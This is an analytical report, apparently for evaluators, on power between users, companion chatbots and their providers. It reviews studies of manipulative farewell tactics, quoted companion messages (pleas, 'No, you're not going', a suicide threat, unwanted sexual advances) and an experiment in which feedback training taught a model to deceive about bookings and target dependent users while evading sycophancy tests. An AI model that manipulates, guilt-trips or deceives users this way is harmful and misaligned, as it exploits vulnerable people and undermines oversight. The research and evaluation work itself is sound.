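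The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The paper's abstract gives an overall figure of 43%, but its results section gives 37.4%, or 374 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps other than Flourish. Including Flourish would lower the share to 31%. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), a notice for a talk that De Freitas gave in August 2026, gives the figure as "over one-third". The 37.4% figure is therefore the better one to cite, with a note that it excludes Flourish.

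These replies came after only four exchanges, so a shared history can't explain them. Flourish's result suggests that a companion chatbot doesn't have to plead with users to stay, although one app can't show why it differs from the other five. General-purpose models can also let users leave. In a test conversation in *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety evaluation for AI companions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite didn't try to stop a user who wanted to leave.

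#### How long people stayed

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes to a chatbot named Jessie. The software then prompted them to say goodbye, and Jessie gave one of six replies. Participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Jessie's reply | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
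|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (neutral goodbye) | – | A wish for a calm and peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Premature exit | 34.2% | "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Emotional neglect | 21.1% | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Pressure to respond | 19.8% | "You're just going to leave?" | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Fear of missing out | 15.5% | "I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
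| Physical or coercive restraint | 13.4% | "No, you're not going." | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3.2% | Not tested | – | – |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics. Every tactic tested kept people chatting longer than the neutral goodbye did. The paper's headline increase of "up to 14×" is in messages sent, and it is so large partly because people who received the neutral goodbye sent almost none. The promise of one more thing kept people chatting for about 82 extra seconds, and the plea "I need you" for about 26.

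Those seconds are weak evidence of power in Emerson's sense, which requires someone to do what they would rather not do. The participants had said goodbye on instruction, so some may not have particularly wanted to leave. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant wrote again after Jessie's reply. In about three quarters of these, the person repeated that they were leaving. Around 43% replied politely, sometimes reassuring the chatbot, and about 15% objected. Someone who keeps typing out of politeness to a chatbot while trying to leave does seem to be giving way slightly.

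The reasons people stayed also differed. Curiosity explained part of the effect of the "one more thing" reply. Anger explained part of the increase in messages under every tactic but none of the increase in time, which fits people sending an angry reply and then leaving. One participant who received the restraint message wrote "weirdo...". A person who stays to tell a chatbot off is not obviously in its power, although the reply would count as engagement in the app's statistics. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effect.

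In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the researchers varied how long the conversation lasted before the goodbye. The "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes as after 15. This is consistent with informational power, which doesn't rely on closeness.

#### When the tactics backfire

In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a brief exchange, imagined that they were using the app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after "I need you" and 74 after the restraint message. It was 43 after the "one more thing" reply, so the most effective tactic did not make people more likely to say they would quit. Threats and neediness seem to reduce whatever power the chatbot has over people, at least those with no attachment to it.

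In an interview for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas suggested that people are bad at noticing manipulation that plays on their fear of missing out. In his own experiment, though, readers rated the fear-of-missing-out reply as more manipulative than the neutral one, so they may have noticed the manipulation without minding it. According to the notice for his August talk, curiosity has less effect on people who perceive manipulative intent, so a user who recognises the manipulation has some defence.

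None of these experiments tested a plea on someone like Mara, who has talked to the same companion for five months. De Freitas and colleagues didn't expect guilt to matter much between strangers, since it usually arises in close relationships. They add that longer or more intimate contact could strengthen tactics that rely on guilt. An evaluator would learn more by checking Mara's own logs for how long she stays after saying goodnight when the chatbot pleads and when it doesn't.

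### Companions that claim to need the user

Chen and Hiniker studied relationships that had lasted at least a month and up to two years. Their participants were between 18 and 25 when the relationships began, came from seven countries, and used general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude as well as companion apps. The researchers interviewed each participant for about an hour, and thirteen participants also shared parts of their chat histories.

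Several companions said they had needs of their own. One participant told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying and asked how it was. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it when he was busy or his life improved, and he immediately asked what was worrying it. A woman said good morning to her companion and told him she loved him. He kept asking whether she really did, and wouldn't believe her when she swore that she did. French and Raven's original list doesn't cover this well, because the companion appears as the weaker party. It fits Raven's later idea that people feel obliged to help those who can't help themselves.

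Some chatbots also moved the relationship forward. One woman's romance with an AI began when it ended an essay it wrote for her by thanking "my human partner". When she asked what it had just written, it asked whether she would be willing, and she agreed. A Character.AI companion took another user to an imaginary playground and more or less proposed to her.

The same user later received unwanted sexual advances from her chatbot. While she was describing the two of them having dinner, it wrote that it couldn't control itself and that she looked delicious. She told it to stop, and it apologised and then started again. Another participant argued with her companion about its habit of steering every conversation towards sex, and it answered that sexuality was part of its nature. When a user's refusal has no effect on the next message, that is good evidence that she doesn't control the conversation,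 even if she controls other things.

The most serious case involved the companion that had proposed. Another user had based him on a book character who had a mental illness. The participant didn't know the book and at first took him for a gentleman, but he later called her an idiot and told her not to wear a dress to a party. When she tried to break up with him, he wrote, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She left. The threat frightened her even though she knew he wasn't real, and she said she was scared to try such a relationship again.

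#### Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns

Chen and Hiniker call such behaviour *Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*. These are interface patterns that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users act in the product's interests instead of their own. The term extends the older idea of *dark patterns*, designs that trick or pressure people into giving up money, time or data. Hiniker and colleagues had introduced it at a workshop in April 2026 with seven types:

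- baiting users into arguments
- isolating them from other people
- manufacturing intimacy
- endlessly coaxing them to continue
- soliciting care
- offering excessive validation
- gaslighting

The term has fewer requirements than most clinical labels because it presupposes neither an ongoing relationship nor dependence. One of its older examples is *confirmshaming*, in which a website words the button for refusing an offer to make the customer feel bad, such as "No, I like paying full price". A shop can do that to a first-time visitor. The definition also requires that the user act against her own interests, which is harder to establish. Even when a transcript includes a message asking for care, it is often unclear whether giving that care was bad for the user. The workshop paper also uses "gaslighting" loosely, applying it to the conversation about medication although nothing it quotes shows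 the user coming to doubt her own mind.

The study shows that these things happen on several unrelated products, but not how often. Sixteen participants are too few to estimate frequency from, and some had posted publicly about their relationships, so they may be unusually involved. Participants also chose which excerpts to share. Chen and Hiniker write that AI companions "are designed to hold onto their users", but chat excerpts and interviews can't show why the chatbots wrote what they did. De Freitas and colleagues are more cautious, leaving open whether the farewell tactics come from developers' instructions, optimisation or side effects of training.

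### What users can do to their chatbots

A sceptic could accept all these cases and still think that the user has most of the power. Mara can close the app or delete it. She can also rewrite the chatbot's character, or erase its last remark and have it try again, and a woman with an abusive husband can do neither. When the companion's threat of suicide failed to keep Chen and Hiniker's participant from leaving, it had no other way to stop them. Six of the 16 relationships in the study had already ended.

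*The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 30 Chinese-speaking users who had intimate relationships with AI, many of whom had written their partner's personality themselves. One woman gave up on her AI partners whenever the voice put her off. Another said she often bullied hers and enjoyed his constant apologies. If either of them holds power over the other in that relationship, she does, so an annotator who assumes the user is always the weaker party will sometimes be wrong.

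Many people also find it easy to stop talking to a chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. But the researchers assigned the activities, and someone who seeks out a companion because she is lonely may find it harder to give up.

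Some users find it hard to leave a companion chatbot. One man in Chen and Hiniker's study wanted to leave the app Kindroid but kept going back, drawn by characters that waved and moved their mouths as they spoke. Another participant decided to delete her companion after an exam, and its farewell made her "second-guess everything". Editing a companion's replies can also be uncomfortable. Hiniker and colleagues interviewed a user who sometimes pressed "regenerate" when his companion begged him not to abandon her, which replaced the plea with a new reply. He felt bad afterwards, as if he had erased or ignored what she said.

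Pang and colleagues describe an even clearer case. A woman modelled her AI partner on a man who had rejected her, and wrote into its instructions that he didn't like her. When she asked whether she could be his girlfriend, the chatbot said no. She felt rejected again, even though she had full control over the persona and had more or less written the refusal herself.

#### Ending a conversation and steering it

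Yun and colleagues' study of Day helps explain how both sides can be right. At the start of each session, one model read the participant's whole chat history and wrote a profile of them and goals for the conversation. A second model then talked to the participant with this plan in its prompt. In one mode, Day pursued a subject in depth even when the participant tried to deflect it. In the other, it got "bored" and changed the subject. Participants did not know about these plans until an interview at the end.

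Participants controlled when a conversation began and ended. One woman broke off an annoying session after ten messages. Some also resisted within the conversation, such as one who answered Day's questions with her own "so that he would work for me, not me for him". But Day's suggestions shaped much of what they talked about. One man said that it had "railroaded the conversation into different paths", and another participant changed her behaviour because Day had expressed feelings and she felt bad for it. After seeing the plans, 12 of the 22 wanted ways to set limits, such as telling Day to stop digging when they were tired.

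The study gives better evidence about whether a chatbot can steer a conversation than about whether users can leave it. The researchers paid participants for a fixed minimum of sessions, and neither of Day's two strategies included resisting a user's goodbye. The researchers recruited mostly students and young professionals through acquaintances and didn't select them for loneliness or dependence. Someone who relied on Day for comfort might have found it harder to stop after ten messages.

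Being able to end a relationship doesn't prevent the other party from having power within it. An employer can dismiss her accountant at any time and still lose money to him. The sceptic's case is therefore strongest against claims that a chatbot traps its users, and much weaker against claims that it influences them while they stay. An evaluator should record separately who can end the conversation, who usually decides what it is about, and whether one party has a plan that the other can't see. In Mara's case, only part of the first question has been answered so far. She can leave, but nobody has checked how often the chatbot's pleading delays her.

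### Whether a system with no stake can hold power

One might still object that only someone who wants something can have power. The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the chance of carrying out one's own will within a social relationship, even against resistance. A language model gains nothing if Mara stays for another half hour, and it may have no will to carry out. If so, under Weber's definition it could only transmit the power of whoever set it up, as a parking meter transmits the power of the council.

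The idea that a chatbot transmits someone else's power fits Day fairly well. Yun and colleagues wrote its two strategies, and the models worked out the details and carried them out. The idea doesn't fit Sydney, a persona that Microsoft had tried to suppress, so it is hard to say whose will Roose was facing. The suicide threat is an intermediate case. Somebody chose to base a companion on a character with a mental illness, but may never have imagined it threatening to kill itself. A message can frighten a user or keep her talking even though nobody meant it to, and in that case the chatbot isn't transmitting anyone's power.

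Emerson's definition and French and Raven's avoid this difficulty because they start with what the target wants or believes and what the other party can do about it. A chatbot can have power in this sense without wanting anything. By the principle of least interest, its indifference is even an advantage, since the user can't punish it by leaving. Pleas such as "I need you" hide this advantage by presenting the chatbot as the one with the most to lose.

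The target-based definitions seem better for judging whether a clinical label's power condition is met. Stern allows a target to confer power on a gaslighter by deferring to him, and a user can defer to a chatbot in the same way. Whether anyone intends to use that power is a separate question, but it can still decide a case, because coercive control also requires an aim of domination. If the model has no aims, an evaluator who wants to apply that label has to look for such an aim among the people who built or run the chatbot.

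## What power the company has, and how to divide power between company and model

The company that runs Mara's chatbot can raise the price of the app, delete what the software has stored about her or close the service, all without sending her a message. The chatbot can plead with her to stay for another half hour, but it can't do any of those things.

### The provider's levers

| Lever | What the provider decides | What it changes for the user |
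|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Which kinds of reply the training rewards | The companion's general manner towards everyone |
| System prompt | The standing instructions for an app or persona | How the companion describes itself, what it refuses to discuss and how it responds to a goodbye |
| Memory design | What the software saves, retrieves and deletes | What the companion can recall, and what she could take to another app |
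| Price | Who pays, and for which features | Whether she can afford to continue |
| Update | When to replace the model, the system prompt or the filters | A familiar companion behaves differently |
| Shutdown | When the service ends | She loses the companion, and perhaps the record of their conversations |

A provider that licenses its model from another company controls the training objective only indirectly, through its choice of model.

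Meta trains its own models. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company developed 15 versions of a model for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with the stated goal of increasing engagement. Annotators compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one, and the team trained a second model to predict their choices. The team then trained the chat model to produce replies that the second model scored highly. To select some of the training examples, they also used a prediction of whether the user would write again within ten minutes.

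After the public launch in July 2024, the team tested each new version on randomly chosen users for seven days. Seven of the eight versions increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. These gains show that a company can change how much people talk to its chatbots without anyone deciding how to treat a particular user. They don't show manipulation, since people also talk longer to a more entertaining character.

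The training also made characters follow their system prompts more closely. In chats where testers mildly challenged the characters, the rate at which they broke their instructions fell from 26.6% in the second version to 5.8% in the eighth. This gives whoever writes the system prompt more control over the model's behaviour. On Meta's platform, that may be another user, because people can create characters and share them.

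The design of a chatbot's memory can lead it to deny its own words. If the software kept no record of a sentence that Mara remembers, the chatbot may deny writing it simply because nothing in its context window shows that it did.

The company can make the companion's attention conditional on a monthly payment, which gives the company a kind of reward power that the chatbot usually lacks. By Emerson's reasoning, a user with few alternatives would accept a larger price increase than a user with many.

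### Lange's argument about unilateral revision

In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, the philosopher Benjamin Lange (2026) argues that the provider's control makes relationships with AI companions unlike any between two people. He identifies three parties: the user, the AI system, and the provider, which governs from outside how the AI responds. The conversation seems to have only two participants because the user talks to an AI with a name, a manner and a memory. Lange counts only the user and the provider as agents, yet the user places her trust in the AI.

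He then proposes three conditions that a sound two-party relationship has to meet.

| Condition | What it requires | Why companion chatbots fail it, according to Lange |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Each party's contributions come from within the interaction, not from an outsider's specifications | The provider specifies the companion's tone, limits and style, and the model improvises within them |
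| Non-Control | No outsider can decide or alter at will how either party engages | The provider can rewrite the companion overnight |
| Non-Substitutability | No outsider can replace or discontinue either party while the interaction formally continues | A new model can take over the old name and chat history |

The conditions are necessary for a good relationship but not sufficient. Lange thinks that both friendships and a customer's daily chats with a barista meet them. The barista's manager sets her hours and uniform but not her personality. A friend can be independent even though her upbringing shaped her character, because the character is now her own and can withstand outside pressure.

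Lange calls the provider's power over the AI *constitutive control*. The provider determines how the AI responds, can change this without the AI's consent or resistance, and can end the AI's continuing identity. Outsiders may have one of these powers over a person, but not all three. A provider has *unilateral relationship revision power* when it can rewrite how the AI interacts with a user from outside the interaction, and the user can't hold it accountable within the interaction.

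Lange compares this with *Cyrano de Bergerac*, the play in which Cyrano feeds Christian the words that win Roxane. Even if Roxane knew about the arrangement, she couldn't hold Christian answerable for words that weren't his, and she couldn't reach Cyrano by speaking to Christian.

To show that a provider can wrong its users merely by designing an app this way, Lange adds two premises:

1. Anyone who deliberately leads others to rely on them takes on obligations. A financial firm whose advisers follow a script for winning clients' trust can't excuse itself by saying that it never promised anything.
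2. It is a further wrong to create an environment that encourages expectations it cannot sustain, even if the firm compensates its clients fairly and warns them of changes.

Companion apps encourage users to expect the commitment and answerability of a personal relationship. Lange therefore concludes that designing them with the power to do this is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning there is a weighty reason against it, which other considerations could outweigh. Suppose Mara tells her companion about an illness and it promises to keep asking how she is. The promise binds nobody in the conversation. If an update makes the companion indifferent, the companion can apologise, but it didn't make the decision. The company could restore the old version, but Lange would count that as another product decision rather than a reconciliation.

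#### Objections

A provider can rewrite a companion's temperament and keep the same companion in place, which parents can't do with a nanny. They set her duties and hours and can dismiss her, but if they dislike her temperament, they have to hire someone else. Lange also thinks that a disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't cancel obligations that arise from the reliance a product continues to encourage. He accepts that novelists also control characters whom readers love, but a novel doesn't cultivate the norms of a relationship through sustained two-way conversation. Even if the provider has no malice and never releases a harmful update, there is still a gap between what an app encourages users to expect and what it can sustain.

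Lange has more trouble with the objection that users know they are talking to software. He answers that months of attentive, personal replies create expectations whatever the user believes, and that providers design the replies to do this. This claim is partly empirical, and probably holds for some users but not others. Someone who has already been through two updates may grieve over the third without having expected the companion to stay the same.

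Some chatbots may also not fail the Independence condition in the way Lange describes. Nobody at Microsoft specified that Sydney should declare its love. Lange could answer that a provider only has to control the limits on a model's replies, not each reply, and Microsoft did soon tighten those limits. An evaluator can leave this dispute open, because the provider's power to update or close a companion concerns only the other two conditions. An evaluator who only wants to record who has power over Mara doesn't need the moral premises either.

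### Control through intimacy

A provider could have this power and never use it to its own advantage, but Fraser and colleagues are concerned that commercial providers will. They describe control *of* intimacy and control *through* intimacy. A provider controls intimacy when it decides how affectionate a companion is, what the companion remembers and when it is available. A provider gains control through intimacy when users' reliance on the companion lets the provider shape their emotions and expectations.

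Companies profit from long conversations and from the personal data in them, so they have a reason to build companions that are always available and affirming. These companions can do harm even if nobody intends it. Fraser and colleagues compare the result to pollution, where a company keeps the profits while other people bear much of the harm.

Past updates leave little doubt that providers control how intimate their companion chatbots are. There is much weaker evidence that providers gain control through that intimacy, and the argument that they do rests mostly on commercial incentives. Meta's tests show that a company can increase engagement, but not that intimacy caused the increase or that anyone did something they would rather not have done.

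### What happened when providers changed or closed companions

In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about Replika's risks to children. Luka, the company that runs Replika, then abruptly removed erotic role-play, including for adult subscribers outside Italy. Lange quotes users who found their companions "cold" and "a different person". In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, with GPT-5, which many users found colder.

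Julian De Freitas, who led the study of farewells, and his colleagues compared Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that they analysed 54,861 posts from forums about the two products.

| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the change | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the change | 38% | 33% |
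| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

The increase was larger for Replika, at 25 percentage points compared with 13. This could be because Replika is explicitly about intimate relationships, or because OpenAI had advertised the launch of GPT-5 in advance. Two cases aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. De Freitas noted that the study measured the language of posts, not users' clinical condition, and that people who post on Reddit are not typical users. Unhappy users may also post more after an update, so the percentages don't show what share of users were upset.

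De Freitas is concerned that attachment to a chatbot leaves people exposed to the company's decisions, though he doesn't consider the attachment itself a problem. An article from Harvard reports his view that abrupt updates can cause a companion to respond inconsistently to its users, which can make them anxious.

A company can also shut a chatbot down permanently. When the companion app Soulmate was about to close in 2023, the researcher Jaime Banks obtained ethics approval within about a day and asked for volunteers on a user forum. Dozens replied. She told Scientific American that they expressed deep grief although they understood that the chatbot wasn't a person. They commonly said that their feelings about the connection were real even if the companion wasn't. Their replies show that knowing what a chatbot is doesn't always prevent grief, though they don't show how most Soulmate users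 felt. The design study *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) proposes that platforms give users some closure when a companion ends and direct them towards human connection.

#### Interviews with people who had AI companions

Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, interviewed 13 people with AI companions, surveyed 43 and analysed 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. Most of the forum's discussion was about ChatGPT. They write that OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with little warning. This is compatible with Boles's account if OpenAI advertised the new model but said little about removing the old one. The forum's tone had been slowly improving before the new model's release and slowly worsened afterwards.

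Participants often described the change as something the company had done to their companions. One said that the companion had been "lobotomized", and another said that OpenAI refused to let him speak. But the change rarely ended the relationship. People saved documents about their shared history, rewrote the companion's instructions or moved it to another company's model. Survey respondents said that they themselves had the most influence on the relationship, followed by the companion and then the company. The difference between respondents and the company was statistically significant, but the companion's lead over the company was not.

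These users had more options than Lange's argument might suggest. A provider has less power over a user who can rebuild her companion elsewhere, even imperfectly. The sample favours such users, though, because the survey excluded anyone whose relationship had lasted less than two months and the researchers recruited from communities that share techniques for preserving companions.

Some people objected to losing GPT-4o for more practical reasons. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* reports that, in a study of posts from the #Keep4o protest on X, about 27% contained signs of attachment and about 13% concerned reliance on the model for work. An evaluator therefore shouldn't treat every complaint about an update as evidence of attachment.

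### Protective changes and indifferent companies

A defender of the companies could point out that several of these changes protected people. Luka acted after a regulator raised concerns about children, and GPT-5 flattered users less. One of Lee and colleagues' respondents welcomed a companion that was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". According to Fraser and colleagues, OpenAI has also introduced a system that moves users to a less emotive model when it detects severe distress. It would be unreasonable to blame a provider for having that power.

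These facts bear on whether a provider used its power well, but they don't show that it lacked power. A parent who has good reasons for a child's bedtime is still the one who decides it. A protective change can also do harm, even when it is justified, because users feel a loss. Luka's change affected adults as well as the children it was meant to protect. Fraser and colleagues think that providers should introduce restrictions gradually and with adequate notice.

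A company can have power over users without intending anything towards any one of them, just as a central bank has power over borrowers it has never heard of. Nobody at Luka decided to make a particular user's companion cold. That is a good reason to doubt that a company practises coercive control in Evan Stark's sense, which requires one person to aim at dominating another, but it doesn't show that the company lacks power.

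The principle of least interest also implies that a company's indifference to individual users puts each of them in a weak position. Users have more power when they act together. Fraser and colleagues report that OpenAI restored some of the features that simulated intimacy after users protested. This is consistent with Emerson's theory, in which weaker parties can reduce a power disadvantage by forming coalitions.

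The defence also assumes that nobody receives individual treatment unless someone singles them out. An experiment from 2024 gives a reason to doubt that.

### Manipulation that nobody asked for

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small model, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In each round, the model replied to many simulated users, and the training then made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The model had already had safety training and behaved acceptably in most of the test situations, and nobody instructed it to manipulate.

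| Situation | What the simulated users rewarded or punished | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | They rewarded support for a harmful desire | To encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Booking a ticket | They punished reports that the booking had failed | To say that it had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea |
| Advice about a risky act | They gave better ratings later if they had gone ahead | To leave out the risks |
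| Political questions | They rewarded agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In another version of the therapy experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to give appropriate advice to the rest. It told them apart using clues in the conversation, and the effect persisted when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility. Signs of dependence in a user's messages may therefore be enough for training to teach the model to manipulate her, without anyone at the company knowing about her.

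The researchers had trouble preventing this. Adding conventional safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the booking data, the trained model stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from making them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, behaved similarly.

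The researchers did not instruct the models to manipulate, but they did build simulated users who rewarded manipulation. They did not test the models on real users, and the models are small by current standards. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in real products.

#### What has happened since

A similar problem affected real users after OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had not intended this and began to withdraw the update three days later. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its changes weakened what had been the main reward.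 In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

This confirms that training on user feedback can produce behaviour a company doesn't want. But OpenAI described a general tendency to flatter, so the episode doesn't show that a commercial chatbot has learned to single out vulnerable users.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce replies that people prefer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves mathematically that this training increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are more common among the highly rated replies than among all the model's possible replies. For example, if 40% of possible replies flatter the user but 60% of the highly rated ones do, training towards high ratings will make flattery more common. In tests on several models, the difference between these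 two rates predicted whether training would make a model more or less sycophantic.

Companies still use such signals. Meta's team selected training examples partly by predicting which replies would get a thumbs-up, but it relied mainly on trained annotators because it found users' behaviour too noisy.

### A procedure for dividing the power

When a chatbot pleads with a user, the cause may be the provider's instructions, the model's training or both. An evaluator can look for the cause by changing one at a time.

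1. **Hold the model fixed and vary the provider's instructions.** Send the same goodbye, with the same stored notes about the user, under the current system prompt and under a neutral one. If the pleading stops, it depended on the instructions.
2. **Hold the app fixed and vary the model.** Keep the persona, instructions and notes, and let a different model write the replies. If the pleading stops, it depended on the original model's training.
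3. **Ask what would remain if the user ran the chatbot herself.** Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, whose developer has published its parameters, and run it on their own machine. No company could then change its instructions, raise its price or switch it off.

Kirk and colleagues carried out a version of the first step. All five of their chatbots used the same model, Llama-3.1-70B, so the differences in users' sadness at parting came from how relationship-seeking the researchers had made each chatbot. They did this by changing the model's internal activity instead of its instructions, but a provider can control both. Comparing existing apps is less informative because the one app whose farewells were never manipulative may have differed from the others in its model as well as its instructions.

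Some of Lee and colleagues' participants tried something like the second step when they moved a companion to another company's model. They kept the name, instructions and written memories, but the character still changed. They found Claude kind but less spontaneous than GPT-4o, and complained that Grok behaved like a "frat-boy". This suggests that a companion's character depends partly on the model's training, although each company's system prompt and filters may also have contributed to the change.

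The third step is to separate power over the companion from power within the conversation. Lange accepts that his argument doesn't cover a companion that runs on the user's own machine and whose properties she controls, because no outsider can revise it. But if training made the model prone to plead with users to stay, it may still do so, and a lonely user may still stay. The developer's past choices would still affect her, although the developer can no longer change the companion.

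#### Reading the results

The first two steps work best together because the model and the instructions may matter only in combination. The invented figures below show how often a chatbot pleads in each of three possible outcomes.

| Current model, current instructions | Current model, neutral instructions | Other model, current instructions | Other model, neutral instructions | What the pleading depends on |
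|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 60% | 5% | The instructions |
| 60% | 60% | 5% | 5% | The model |
| 60% | 5% | 5% | 5% | Both together |

In the last row, changing the instructions lowers the rate by 55 percentage points, and so does changing the model. Adding these effects gives 110 points, twice the difference to be explained, so it would make no sense to say that the company contributed half the pleading and the model the other half. A system prompt that says "show the user how much she matters to you" might produce this pattern if one model responds to it by pleading and another by being polite.

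Chatbots' replies vary at random, so one goodbye per condition isn't enough. With 100 goodbyes, a measured rate of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

Even if the pleading depends on the model, the provider may still be responsible for it. If the provider trained the model, its training objective may have caused the pleading. If the provider licensed the model, it still chose that model and could have tested how the model replied to a goodbye.

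### Three positions on who has the power

Ordinary users disagree about this. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT's flattery. Many users thought it was a deliberate business decision, a few attributed it to training on human feedback, and some blamed users themselves. People who study chatbots hold three defensible positions.

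| Position | What it explains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Only the company has power | Prices, updates and shutdowns, and why one model can behave differently in two apps | Behaviour that nobody at the company chose, and a model that pleads on the user's own machine |
| The model has power as well | How a user can give way to a chatbot whose behaviour surprised its own provider | That the model chose neither its training nor its instructions |
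| The company and the model form a joint system | Pleading that occurs only when a certain model receives certain instructions | Which part someone could change, and who could change it |

A company that trains a model on thumbs-up ratings seems responsible for the results, because it chose that signal and could have checked what the training produced. Someone who thinks that only the company has power can therefore explain the experiment by Williams and colleagues as negligence. But the company can be responsible for something the model did. We would say that a dog bit the postman even if its owner was responsible for the bite and had neither ordered nor wanted it.

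The joint view describes the user's experience best, because she deals with one companion and doesn't know which part produced a reply. Its practical weakness is that concluding "the system" pleaded with Mara doesn't show whether to rewrite a sentence in the system prompt or retrain the model.

The second position seems the most useful for judging cases, as long as "power" is used in Emerson's sense and doesn't imply a will. The evaluator can then record the model's power within the conversation separately from the company's power to revise or end the companion. If tests show that a behaviour needs both the model and the instructions, the evaluator should record both as causes instead of choosing between them. Whether a company is legally liable is a different question.

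### Mara's pleading chatbot and its update

Mara's provider could run all four combinations with her stored notes. An outside evaluator usually can't, because the company controls the system prompt and the choice of model. The evaluator can still open a new account in the same app and say goodbye to several personas, including Mara's. If they all plead, neither Mara's history nor the persona she chose is likely to be the main cause. If only hers pleads, the evaluator should look at the persona's description, since Mara may have asked for a clingy companion.

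The chatbot's behavior can also be compared before and after the update in the fourth month. If the pleading began within days of the update, the update is the likely cause, but a single release can change the model, the instructions and the filters together, so the timing alone doesn't show which change was responsible. If the chatbot had pleaded just as often before, whatever the update changed probably had little effect on the pleading. The cause could then be an instruction the provider left in place or a tendency the old and new models share.

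The provider had power over the update itself. No experiment is needed to establish this, because the provider decided what would change and when, and the model had no part in the decision. Mara could complain to the chatbot about its new personality, but her complaint would not reach anyone who could restore the old one. If she had run the model on her own machine, she could have kept the old version for as long as she liked, but it might have continued to plead with her.

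The provider had less power over her if it warned her, let her keep the earlier version for a while, or let her export the companion's memories. An evaluator should ask about each of these.

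## Which clinical labels fit what chatbots do

The table shows how well each of the five clinical labels fits Mara's case and chatbot use more generally. A label *fits* if the behaviour meets its preconditions when "person" is read to include a chatbot. It *fits in part* if the leading accounts disagree or it is doubtful whether a precondition is met, and it *does not fit* if a defining precondition is missing.

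| Label | Single session | Months of companion use | Mara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaslighting | Fits in part: one denial can be enough for Kirk-Giannini, but not for Stern | Fits in part, if the chatbot keeps undermining the user's trust in her own mind | Fits in part at most, and only if she gave the denial weight or came to doubt herself |
| Love bombing | Fits in part: the affection may qualify, but one session can't show what follows | Fits, if the first weeks' messages were unusually intense and she had not asked for them | Undecided until someone reads the first weeks' logs |
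| Emotional blackmail | Does not fit | Fits in part, if the chatbot backs a demand with a threat | Does not fit, because pleading is not a threat |
| Traumatic bonding | Does not fit | Fits in part, if kindness alternates with mistreatment | Does not fit |
| Coercive control | Does not fit | Does not fit, although single tactics such as isolation may occur | Does not fit |

### Gaslighting

Suppose Mara reminds the chatbot of something it wrote last week, and it replies that it never wrote that. It may have no record of the sentence. Now suppose instead that over six weeks it denies a dozen of its own remarks, tells her each time that she has seemed confused lately, adds that her friends must have noticed, and offers to keep track of things for her. The chatbot makes false denials in both cases, but in the second it also treats each disagreement as evidence that she is confused and offers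 itself as the solution, which is much closer to what Gregory does to Paula in the film.

Even this campaign would not count as gaslighting on every account, because Stern and Abramson require an aim. If someone had written "make her rely on your memory instead of her own" into the system prompt, the aim would be easy to identify as that person's. Without such an instruction, the campaign is still gaslighting on Klein's account, provided Mara comes to doubt herself, and probably on Kirk-Giannini's, once an evaluator amends his definition to cover chatbots.

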